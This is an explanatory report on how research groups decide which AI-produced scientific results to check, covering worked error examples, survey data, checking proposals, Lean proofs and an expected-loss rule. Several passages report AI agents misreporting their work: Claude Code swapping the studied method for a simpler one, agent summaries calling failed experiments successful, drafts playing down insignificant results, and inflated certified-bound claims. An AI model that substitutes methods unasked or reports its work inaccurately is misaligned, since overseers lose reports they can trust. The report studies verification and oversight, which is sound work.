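# How to decide which AI-produced scientific results to check, and how thoroughly

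## What does checking an AI-produced result involve, and why is not everything checked?

Checking a scientific result means finding out whether it is right without simply trusting whoever or whatever produced it. Scientists have always done this selectively. A supervisor reproduces one or two of a student's figures, and journal referees read the argument but seldom examine the data. AI has increased the number of results to check. A research agent, which is a language model with a goal and tools such as a code interpreter, can clean a dataset, write and run the analysis, draft the conclusions, and then do the same for a hundred more questions. The people able to judge those conclusions can't keep up, so a group that uses such agents has to decide which results to check closely, which to check briefly and which to accept unchecked.

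A result here is a single output that can be right or wrong by itself, such as a number, a figure, a statement in a report, or a proof. A long report from an agent may contain hundreds of results, some of which depend on others. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a set of interviews with the company's researchers, Vivek Natarajan warns that "a single hallucinated claim on page 10" can invalidate an entire output. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise.

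### From dataset to finding

In an invented example, a hospital group has records of 200 patients, 100 of whom took a certain drug, and asks an agent whether the drug lowers a marker of inflammation in the blood. Each patient was supposed to give blood four times. The drug does nothing, and the marker averages 50 units in every patient, but nobody in the group knows this.

The agent begins by reading the files. Two of the untreated patients never came, and the laboratory entered 999, its code for a missing sample, for each of them. If the agent treats 999 as a measurement, the average of the untreated group rises from 50 to 69, and the drug appears to lower the marker by 19 units.

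Next, the agent writes code to join the readings to the lists of who took the drug. The lists came from two clinics, one of which used 1 for "treated" while the other used 0. If the code doesn't account for this difference, it still runs without an error message but mixes treated patients with untreated ones.

The agent then chooses a statistical test. The usual test for comparing two averages assumes that every measurement is independent, but four readings from one person are not. If readings from the same patient correlate at 0.8, treating them as independent makes the estimated uncertainty too small by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.84. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 1.2 standard errors in about 23% of such studies. The wrong test makes a difference of 1.2 standard errors look like 2.2, with a reported probability of about 3%, which counts as a finding under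 the common 5% convention.

The same step can introduce a less visible fault. An agent can test twenty subgroups (smokers, women, patients over sixty) as easily as one. If the drug does nothing and the twenty tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who sees only the subgroup that passed can't tell that nineteen others were tested.

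Last, the agent puts the number into words. "Patients who took the drug had lower readings" may be true even if "the drug lowers inflammation" is false, because doctors may have given the drug to healthier people. Interpretation has caused trouble in real projects too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how the project had identified those compounds showed how much its count of successes depended on reliable identification. The survey also lists faults not covered by the hospital example, including citations to nonexistent works and comparisons against a weak rival method.

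### Four levels of checking

The lowest level is no check at all. This takes no effort at the time, but it lets every error through unless a later step, called a downstream check, reveals the error before it does harm. For example, a group might test each AI-suggested molecule in a dish before going further. There may be no downstream check if a group copies an AI-produced number straight into a dosing table.

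An automated check is software that tests every result for faults that people can state as rules, without a person reading the results. Somebody has to write the rules, but after that, checking each further result takes almost no work. In the hospital case, a ceiling on plausible readings catches the 999s. Counting patients before and after the join does not catch the swapped codes, because no patient goes missing, and few groups would have a rule that covers the wrong test or the causal wording. Automated checks can do more in mathematics. When an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, though a person still has to check that the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

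In a spot check, a person looks at a few of many results, or at a few steps of one result. Checking more takes more work but covers more. In the hospital analysis, a checker may notice the repeated readings within minutes if they open the statistical step, but not if they open the data-cleaning step instead. A person who checks 50 of 1,000 results at random will find, on average, one in twenty of the errors, even if they judge every result they check correctly.

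A full independent check takes the most effort of any level. Someone other than the producer re-derives the result from the data or sources without relying on the producer's work. For the hospital group, a statistician would receive the raw files and the question, write new code, and compare answers only at the end. This can take about as long as the analysis would have taken before there were agents, but it should expose the 999s, the swapped codes and the wrong test.

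Even so, a second analysis of the same data can miss errors. A statistician who is asked about smokers and hasn't seen the agent's nineteen discarded attempts will get the same number as the agent and confirm a fluke. A faulty laboratory instrument would distort both analyses equally, because both start from the same readings.

Re-analysis may do little to settle claims about the physical world. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the journalist Hall gives the example of a predicted protein function, which somebody has to check by making the protein and testing it in a living system. Zitnik (2026) makes a similar point in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Verifying a candidate solution in mathematics or program search takes almost no time or money, whereas each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.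 Because a full check can take anywhere from seconds of computing to months of lab work, no single rule about how much to check will suit every field.

### Batches, error rates and audits

When there are hundreds of results, it makes sense to judge them in batches. A batch is a set of results that the same system produced in the same way, and its error rate is the share of those results that are wrong. Reviewers can find the exact rate only by checking every result, but they can estimate it with a random audit, which is a check of randomly chosen results. Suppose they audit 100 results from a batch of 1,000 and find 4 wrong. They would then estimate that 4% of the other 900, or 36 results, are also wrong, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

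To estimate the error rate from a sample of results, a checker has to choose the sample at random. A checker who picks odd-looking results will probably find more errors per hour, but the error rate among those results is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

A check can also reject a correct result, which is called a false rejection. Suppose that 20 results in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and that a check catches 18 of them but also rejects 5% of the 980 correct ones. It then rejects 18 wrong results and 49 correct ones, so nearly three in four rejections are mistakes. Someone must re-examine the rejected results, or the correct ones among them are lost. As the system that produces the results improves, the proportion of rejections that are mistakes rises, because there are fewer wrong results to catch and more correct ones to reject.

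### Why people cannot check everything

DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, illustrates how testing can fall behind. A research group that comes up with 10 worthwhile candidates a month and can test 8 leaves 2 untested. If AI raises the number of candidates to 100 but testing capacity only to 10, 90 are left untested each month.

Those numbers are an illustration. Survey figures come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a September report by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The report combines answers from 637 active scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists said they used some form of AI every day.

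The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, counting only those who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). DeepTech reports that they were about three quarters of the sample of 637, so the average for the whole sample must be lower. Most of the saved time went back into research, so part of it went into producing more results to check.

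Checking already takes up a noticeable share of the time AI saves scientists. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu called this the "verification tax" and said its size was among the findings that surprised him most. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking can mean work in a wet lab. He expects the verification tax to persist even as models improve, at least in the short and medium term.

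According to Hall, 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

These answers are respondents' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, led the work. The team recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented, as Hall points out. The backlog is also an indirect measure, since it counts ideas awaiting an experiment rather than finished analyses awaiting a check by a second person. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble that the team did not assess how good the waiting hypotheses were. The hours spent on checking are a more direct measure. They suggest that most scientists who gain time from AI do check its output and that checking is already a burden, but they don't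 show whether the checks went to the results that most needed them.

Scientists seem to give some AI output more attention than others. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more expertise. They may also have checked output without following up in the chat, for example by opening the data and redoing a calculation, which the chat logs would not show.

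Time is only part of the problem, because a willing checker may also lack the materials. Ding and colleagues read the papers behind 24 working research systems, most of them in machine learning, and recorded what the developers had made public:

| What the developers disclose | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Program code | 20 (83%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
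| Any method for verifying that an output is new | 9 (38%) |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that a second run can repeat the first. A trace is the step-by-step log of what the agent did. Both affect how much work checking takes. Without a trace, nobody can spot-check the agent's individual steps or count the subgroups it tried and dropped, so the checker has no option between an automated check and redoing the work. Nine of the 24 systems also work in a closed loop, where each result shapes the next step. An outside measurement steers the loop in only one of them, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates agents built on language models. In the other eight, an early error could carry through every later step without an external check.

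The sample is small, and one person did most of the coding. A second coder, who worked from the abstracts of ten systems, agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released materials but only 60% of those about selection. The sample's percentages also cover only what outsiders can see. A laboratory that runs its own agent can keep every log, and this is one of the easier steps it can take to support checking.

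### The two errors

A scheme for choosing which results to check can fail by letting the group act on a wrong result or by using scarce expert time to check results that were right. This report calls the loss from acting on a wrong result the stakes.

Suppose a group's agents produce 200 results a week, 5% of which are wrong, and one expert has 40 hours a week to check them. A full independent check takes four hours, so she can check 10 results. If she picks them at random, then on average she will find half an error a week, spend 38 of her 40 hours confirming correct results, and leave 9.5 wrong results in circulation. Checking everything would take 800 hours a week, or 20 experts with the same hours.

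The 38 hours spent on correct results still have some value. People can rely on the results she has confirmed, and a random draw gives the group an estimate of the error rate that it could get in no other way. But fewer checks would let more errors through, and more checks would use up more hours on correct work. The right balance depends on how much harm the errors would do. One wrong result a month may be trivial if it is a chart label but intolerable if it is a dose. Within the same 40 hours, the expert can catch more errors and spend less time on correct work only by selecting results better than chance. If she could pick out results with an even chance of being wrong, her ten checks would find an average of five errors a week, compared with half of one from a random draw.

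## How do research groups and journals decide what to check now?

Researchers who work with AI agents have proposed two main ways to check the agents' work. Some want a check at every stage. Others want to sort results into tiers, with the same amount of checking for every result in a tier, and save people's time for the most important results. The papers that propose these approaches report no controlled test of either. First-hand accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe looser habits, with researchers mostly deciding case by case.

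### Checking every stage

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports on four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Six agents handled stages such as forming hypotheses, planning experiments and evaluating the output, and the coding agent Claude Code did most of the programming. Three of the four failed.

The first project aimed to teach players of the card game Hanabi to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The model had to fit a complex design into a single file and wrote a program that its own notes described as a skeleton. It also kept reverting to an outdated software library despite instructions to use another.

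In the second project, on planning in unpredictable environments, training had completed less than 1% of its steps after an hour. Claude Code then replaced the method under study with a simpler, standard one. An evaluation agent noticed the substitution, but the experiment would have shown little even without it. The test was so easy that the new method and the method it was compared with both got near-perfect scores, and the agents ran it with only one random seed.

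The third project needed a working copy of an existing system, Dreamer, as the baseline that a new method has to beat. By mistake, the copy received dummy rewards of zero instead of the real ones, so part of it learned nothing. It performed 95% below published benchmarks, which made any comparison with it worthless. The agents discovered this only when they evaluated the finished experiment.

The fourth project was a test of whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot reveal a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around the chatbot's safety training. Inconsistency turned out to be a poor signal, and the agents changed the project into a study of why. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

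Trehan and Chopra concluded that verification must happen at every stage, from ideas and hypotheses to code and results, mainly because errors spread. The false rewards in the third project spoiled the training, the plots and the final comparison, and checking the baseline would have taken much less work than running the experiment built on it. They also want checkers to work from raw logs instead of the agents' summaries, because the summaries repeatedly described failed experiments as successful.

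This position would require less human work than its slogan, "Verify Everything", implies, because Trehan and Chopra would give many of the checks to critic agents, which are AI models instructed to look for faults. Using a critic agent at every stage is still much less thorough than a full independent check of every result.

Four projects without a comparison group are also weak evidence, and they can't show whether more checkpoints would have saved the three that failed. The one that succeeded had only two checkpoints, because a deadline was close, and its code still passed the conference's audit. It was also the easiest of the four, since Trehan and Chopra had picked it to avoid the technical difficulties of the others. People still had to intervene because of degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results, which the automatic draft of the paper had played down.

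The approach also depends on how good the critic agents are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers written by AI agents. The agents themselves, external AI reviewing tools and human experts then reviewed both papers. One tool was lenient, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight in their final reports, although the other AI reviews were far more critical. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study could not show whether the stricter AI reviewers can recognise good work or just reject everything.

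### Mo's three tiers

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Mo (2026) assumes that people cannot review everything. Mo gives the example of a biology laboratory whose AI suggests 10,000 variants of a compound. If 1% of them look good only because of quirks in the dataset, the laboratory could spend months on 100 false leads.

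Mo proposes three tiers of review. In the lightest, software checks consistency and format and runs basic statistical tests. In the middle tier, people inspect a random sample of results plus any the system has flagged. In the heaviest, people fully review high-stakes claims.

Mo also wants fixed checkpoints at which work stops until a person has reviewed it. Four kinds of event would trigger one:

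- a change of stage, for example from exploring the data to testing a hypothesis;
- a drop in the agent's confidence below a set level;
- a resource limit, such as a set number of computing hours or experiments;
- an anomaly, meaning output that departs from the expected pattern.

Some of these triggers might have helped Trehan and Chopra. A limit on computing hours could have stopped their second project before Claude Code replaced the method, and an anomaly check could have caught a baseline that performed 95% below its benchmark. The confidence trigger looks weaker, because their agents reported success despite clear failures, and the trigger never fires if an agent always reports high confidence.

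Mo proposes that people can check an agent's work less in a field where they have already verified it extensively, but should check it more heavily when they apply the agent to something new. Mo doesn't say how many verified results are enough to justify lighter checking, or what should happen when the developer replaces the underlying model.

Mo also separates exploring from asserting, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between how scientists come to an idea and how they justify it. Agents could explore freely, and heavier review would begin when someone wants to claim that a result is true. This would save a lot of work, because most explored ideas never become claims. But the exploration itself can make a claim misleading. In the hospital example, if an agent tried twenty subgroups and reported one, the result would look sound to a reviewer who saw only that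 result.

For this reason the proposal depends on automatic logs of everything the agent does. Mo cites an evaluation by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of two AI systems that write research papers. They found faults, such as cherry-picked benchmarks and results selected after the fact, that readers of the final paper could easily miss. The evaluators needed the logs and code from the whole process to detect these faults.

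Mo has not tested the scheme and presents it as a starting point. Mo does not specify the confidence level, the number of computing hours or the size of the random sample, and does not define "high-stakes". The next section covers the usual definition, which is based on expected loss. Mo also acknowledges drawbacks. Logs take up storage and can expose sensitive data, small groups may struggle with the paperwork, and the tiers could add bureaucracy that delays work.

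*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a review process in which an AI reviewer ranks a paper's claims by whether they are listed as contributions and by how many other claims depend on them. The AI then runs small-scale versions of the experiments, from the top of the ranking down, until it uses up a fixed computing budget. Human reviewers receive a list of the claims that passed, failed or were deferred. Software can compute this ranking for any paper that maps out its claims, but the ranking measures a claim's importance to the paper rather than the harm an error could do. For example, a wrong dose in a secondary table could do the most harm even if no other claim depends on it.

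### What researchers report doing

The largest set of first-hand accounts comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the team asked researchers, most of them at American universities, to describe one recent task in which they used AI to write code and how they decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the answers, and some researchers gave more than one method.

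| How the researcher judged the AI's code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

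Running the code mainly shows that it executes without errors. The program in the hospital example that mixed up the two clinics' codes would have passed this check. Comparing the output with a known result is a stronger check, but only about one account in thirteen mentioned it.

These figures probably understate how much the researchers checked. The team counted only what people wrote about a single remembered episode, and classed vague phrases such as "I tested it" as running the code. Most respondents also used a chatbot for a particular task, so their answers may not describe how people check an agent that runs a whole analysis. These limitations less easily explain why respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported. People who trusted the tool more, or who felt more able to do the work without it, tended to feel surer of their evaluation.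 A researcher's sense of having checked enough may therefore be a poor guide to whether they have.

Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten researchers who study images of tissue check the work of Claude Science, an agent made by Anthropic. Each researcher spent about an hour using it to analyse their own data. The observers rated how closely participants inspected the results on 209 occasions. They recorded 104 glances, 75 close inspections and 22 repeated ones. On the other eight, the participant moved on without looking at an available result.

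Each participant rated ten stages of a typical analysis, and in 75 of the 100 ratings they called inspection essential before trusting the result. They had the least confidence in the agent for sorting cells into types, a stage that also tied for the highest stated need for inspection. In effect, these biologists had informal tiers based on where they expected errors.

In an earlier pilot session, a biologist closely examined the agent's first outlines of cells, then moved on to the later analysis, remarking that others would scrutinise the outlines more. Relying on a later check is reasonable if the others do look, but the work goes unchecked if they assume the first person has already checked it.

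Looking at a result did not always reveal the problem either. One participant noticed unusually large cells and attributed them to the type of tissue, but they appeared because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for outlining cells. Checking could also be slow. After a first failed attempt, the same participant needed 24 minutes to open the cell outlines in a familiar image viewer. The observers were visualisation specialists and did not judge whether the analyses were biologically correct, so the study gives no error rate for the results that participants glanced at or let through.

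*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of agents that worked for weeks with little supervision. The two researchers, at Purdue University, told the agents to make progress in several areas of optimisation theory and physical science but gave them no scientific ideas. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full human review would take about 160 working days, at three days for each of the 53 items, and they think this estimate is more likely too low than too high.

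Two researchers used several levels of checking for results produced by AI agents. Every result had to pass review by an agent with no memory of the work, often one built on another company's model. The agents also proved some results in the formal language Lean. The researchers read part of the output themselves and found no major scientific error, but they acknowledge that this does not establish how much of the rest is sound.

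Stakes had little to do with which results got the strictest check, a proof in Lean. The agents picked the results they judged worth proving, and Gusev and Bernal Neira decided when to ask for proofs, partly by how much of their subscription allowance was left. This is understandable in a demonstration whose results nobody was about to act on, but a group that planned to use the results would need a better reason.

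One episode in their project shows that the checking tools also need to be checked. The agents had built a program that computes bounds for optimisation problems and a second program that certifies the bounds. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, but an auditing agent later found that the certifying program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired it and withdrew the claim. When they rechecked the old records, only 188 bounds passed, and a new run certified 203. About 80 of the original certificates had not justified their bounds, though none of the rejected bounds turned out to be false.

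Other groups leave much of the reading to AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the builders of ScientistTwo, another automated research system, generated 86 papers and assessed them mainly with AI reviewers, while people read 33. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which presents an oversight tool for such systems, suggests that people spend more effort on papers with borderline AI review scores and less on the rest. This makes sense if the scores are roughly right, but bad papers with high scores could go unnoticed unless people also read some high-scoring papers at random.

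None of these groups reports using a written policy on which results a person must check. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the researchers they surveyed relied largely on individual judgement rather than a shared system for testing or review. Gusev and Bernal Neira call on each field to write down which kinds of results it accepts on machine checks alone, which on the judgement of agents, and which only after a person has understood them. These accounts come from universities and small research groups, so they can't show how drug companies decide what to check.

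### Publication as a threshold

Publication is a natural point for heavier checking, because readers did not see how the group arrived at its result. The main rules at this point cover who is responsible. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, both hold that an AI tool cannot be an author. They also hold the human authors responsible for the whole manuscript, including any parts that AI produced. Journals also require authors to state how they used AI, as Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) note in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*.

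These rules make someone answerable for an error, but they don't set how many results that person must check or how thoroughly. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that peer review depends on the author having checked the work first. An author with more agent-written material than they can read may never have checked it, and their signature doesn't show whether they did. Mo would tighten the rule by having each paper name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution.

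The American Economic Association's journals have a data editor whose team tries to reproduce results from the authors' files before publication, but few journals do this. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, most published computational results are never rerun, because rerunning one takes a person days or weeks. Mo says that no major journal requires authors to submit the agent's trace, so a reviewer may be able to rerun the final analysis without seeing how many other analyses the agent tried first.

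Reviewers may not use the extra material that authors supply. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites a study of 201 PLOS articles and their preregistrations, which are dated plans that researchers file before collecting data. Only 14% of the articles had a review that mentioned opening the plan. Some reviewers may have read it without saying so, but the figure suggests that many did not.

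*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) proposes that journals deter false claims by putting a random subset of accepted papers through expensive verification, such as reproducing the results from the code. Suppose a journal audits 5% of papers and an audit always exposes a false claim. If an author gains one unit from a false claim that isn't exposed, the penalty for exposure must be more than 19 units for the author to lose on average (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). A small audit can therefore deter false claims only if the penalty is large. It also does little to prevent agent errors that authors don't know about.

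In April, Fa and Culjak (2026) made a more demanding proposal in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They focus mainly on biomedicine, where agents can quickly produce many plausible analyses of existing data. They argue that a claim made with an agent's help and without an experiment should come with a serious attempt to prove it wrong. Journals would require a package of data and code that anyone can run, and would encourage reviewers to have their own agents try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took too long, but agents can now produce both analyses and attempts to refute them with very little time or effort.

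Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same data from a 2017–2018 American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same units, was 0.005 points higher (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher).

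The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second interval contains the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule that estimate out. Still, whether a reader saw a statistically significant finding would depend on which agent wrote the paper. Since Fa and Culjak told the agents what to find, the demonstration shows how easily someone can steer an analysis, but not how often an agent with neutral instructions gets the answer wrong.

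This also shows a problem with the proposal. Like the second agent, a reviewer's agent told to break a claim can often choose a smaller sample or different adjustments and find a defensible analysis in which the effect disappears. A journal would have to decide which failed attempts count against a claim, and Fa and Culjak give no rule for that.

Hullman objects more broadly to judging papers by such signs. She distinguishes two uses of automated screening. Integrity filtering checks basic requirements, such as real citations and code that reproduces the reported numbers, and current AI is well suited to it. Epistemic filtering uses other detectable signs, such as preregistration or a result that survives changes to the analysis, to judge whether the science is good. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science and found that they often shifted from the first use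 to the second. They showed that software can detect a sign, then treated that sign as a measure of quality.

These signs can mislead in both directions. A real effect may fail to replicate because the second study was too small, while a false one may replicate repeatedly because every study shares the same measurement error. If a result holds in 80% of alternative analyses, that does not make it 80% likely to be true, because somebody chose those analyses rather than sampling them at random. Hullman also used a model fitted to psychology studies to examine two signs, statistical significance and successful replication. In this model, both helped a reviewer judge how strong an effect was relative to the noise, but neither improved on prior knowledge for judging whether the effect's reported direction was right.

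Hullman argues that flags steer reviewers' attention even if, as defenders often point out, a person makes the final decision and can ignore a misleading flag. She adds that authors will learn to produce whatever the software rewards. She would let developers use such signs if they state what each one is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform and when it fails. Her objection also applies to a research group's own choices. A group can reasonably stop a result whose code doesn't run, but it shouldn't exempt a result from checking just because it comes with a preregistration and a tidy set of robustness tests.

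### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the shortage of checking. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17. Mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper later that month, but anyone can rerun the Lean check on a computer.

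People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Eigner and colleagues separate the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. Lean makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it cannot compare the artefact with the claim. For a single theorem this can be a small job, because a reader needs to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The computer checks the hundreds of pages between them.

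Checking takes more work if the reader also wants to know whether the written argument is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a deliberately faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. They asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so someone who saw only the result could have believed that the faulty argument was sound.

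They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof. One step in the written paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version uses m + 5, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written step is wrong. The difference doesn't affect the theorem that Lean verified, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use that step elsewhere, because nobody has machine-checked the stronger version. How much of the written proof a person needs to compare with the Lean version therefore depends on which parts they plan to use.

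Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation in all cases. The proof concerns the worst case, not how often translations go wrong in ordinary papers, but there is some evidence of errors in practice. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translation kept the original meaning. The translation contained many incorrect statements.

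Eigner and colleagues would therefore have people make only the decisions that software cannot. A person states the claims before any tool runs, reviews how the tools interpreted them, and decides what to do about each mismatch. Finally, the person confirms the uncertain entries in a record of which decisions came from the person and which from the AI. If a claim has two readings, one of which could be true and the other false, the system tests both. In a small trial, it refuted one reading of an ambiguous claim and proved the other.

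Even in mathematics, much AI output still lacks this kind of check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written manuscripts at once. About 42% of their main results had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. (A later section describes errors found in 11 OpenAI preprints.) Someone who wants to build on a result without a Lean version has to read the proof, have it translated into Lean, or accept the risk that it is wrong.

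Outside mathematics, a formal proof can cover only part of a result. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that researchers have begun to write theories from chemistry and physics in Lean, with explicit assumptions. A computer can then confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but only measurements can show whether the assumptions fit the physical system. In the hospital example, Lean could verify the formula behind the statistical test, but that check would not detect the two readings of 999 in the data.

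## How do the stakes of a decision set the amount of checking?

Mo reserves the heaviest tier for "high-stakes" claims but doesn't define the term. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, defines the stakes as a loss, usually in money. A research group can multiply that loss by its chance of happening and compare the result with the cost of a check.

### The expected-loss rule

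Let p be the chance that a result is wrong, and L the loss if someone acts on the wrong result. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L, which is the average loss over many similar results. A result with a 10% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $10,000 has an expected loss of $1,000.

Some errors would come to light anyway. If q is the chance that a downstream check catches the error before it does harm, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L. A check by the group then removes only the errors it catches. If it catches an error with chance d and costs c, including expert time, computing and delay, it is worth doing when

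p × d × (1 − q) × L > c

Multiplying d by 1 − q assumes the two checks miss errors independently. In the hospital example, a reviewer and a later committee might both notice the 999s and both miss the swapped codes. The reviewer would then mostly catch errors that the committee would catch anyway, so the formula would overstate the benefit of the review. Therefore, d should be the chance of catching an error that the later step would miss.

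Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Instead of d, this version uses the chance that a result is still wrong after review, which can also account for mistakes the reviewer introduces. The paper is theoretical and reports no trial of the rule.

### Three invented cases

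The numbers in this table are invented. The first case is a plot that a scientist uses to decide what to look at next, the second is a protein that a laboratory plans to target with a drug, and the third is a dose in a clinical trial protocol.

| | Exploratory plot | Drug target | Trial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Chance that the check catches the error (d) | 80% | 80% | 90% |
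| Chance that a downstream check would catch it (q) | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Loss if acted on (L) | $2,000 | $150,000 | $10 million |
| Expected benefit of checking | $24 | $12,600 | $90,000 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $200 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Check it? | No | Yes | Yes |

The dose deserves the most checking, even though it is the least likely of the three results to be wrong. Its chance of error is less than a seventh of the drug target's, but the possible loss is 67 times larger. A group that checked only the results it doubted would check the plot before the dose.

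Dividing c by d × (1 − q) × L gives the chance of error above which a check pays. This is about 2.4% for the drug target and 0.22%, or one in 450, for the dose. For the plot it comes to 125%, which is impossible, so the $200 check would not pay even if the plot were certainly wrong. Lonkar draws the same conclusion about confidence scores, which are a model's own estimates of how likely its outputs are to be right: no single cut-off suits results with different losses and checking costs. (A later section covers ways to estimate p.)

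Whether someone will check the result later matters as much as the other factors. If nobody were going to review the dose again, the benefit of checking it now would double to $180,000. The next section describes paired examples from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that differ in whether a human check follows.

### The cost of false rejections

False rejections add to the cost of a check. If the check rejects a correct result with chance f, and each false rejection costs R, the rule becomes

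p × d × (1 − q) × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

Suppose the check on the drug target rejects 5% of correct targets, and dropping a good target loses $100,000. False rejections then add an average of $4,250 to the check's $2,000 cost, for a total of $6,250, which is still less than the benefit of $12,600. If a good target is worth more than about $249,000, the total cost exceeds the benefit.

The group could instead run a second check on the targets that the first one rejects. About 16% of targets would fail the first check, so if a second check costs $2,000, it would add only $325 per target when averaged over all targets. This is much cheaper than losing good targets, as long as the second check can tell good targets from bad ones.

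In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie and Ye (2026) let their AI checker reject no more than a small, fixed share of correct solutions, instead of assigning a value to each false rejection. Within that limit, the checker is designed to reject as many wrong solutions as possible. This suits a search for a rare proof or compound, where one good result may be worth more than all the hours spent checking. Setting the limit still means deciding how many expert hours a good result is worth.

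### All or nothing

Manufacturers have long had the same problem with incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule for it from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Deming assumed that a final test always reveals a bad part, so the loss from missing one earlier is the cost of repairing the finished product. Under his rule, a factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of one repair, and otherwise inspect none.

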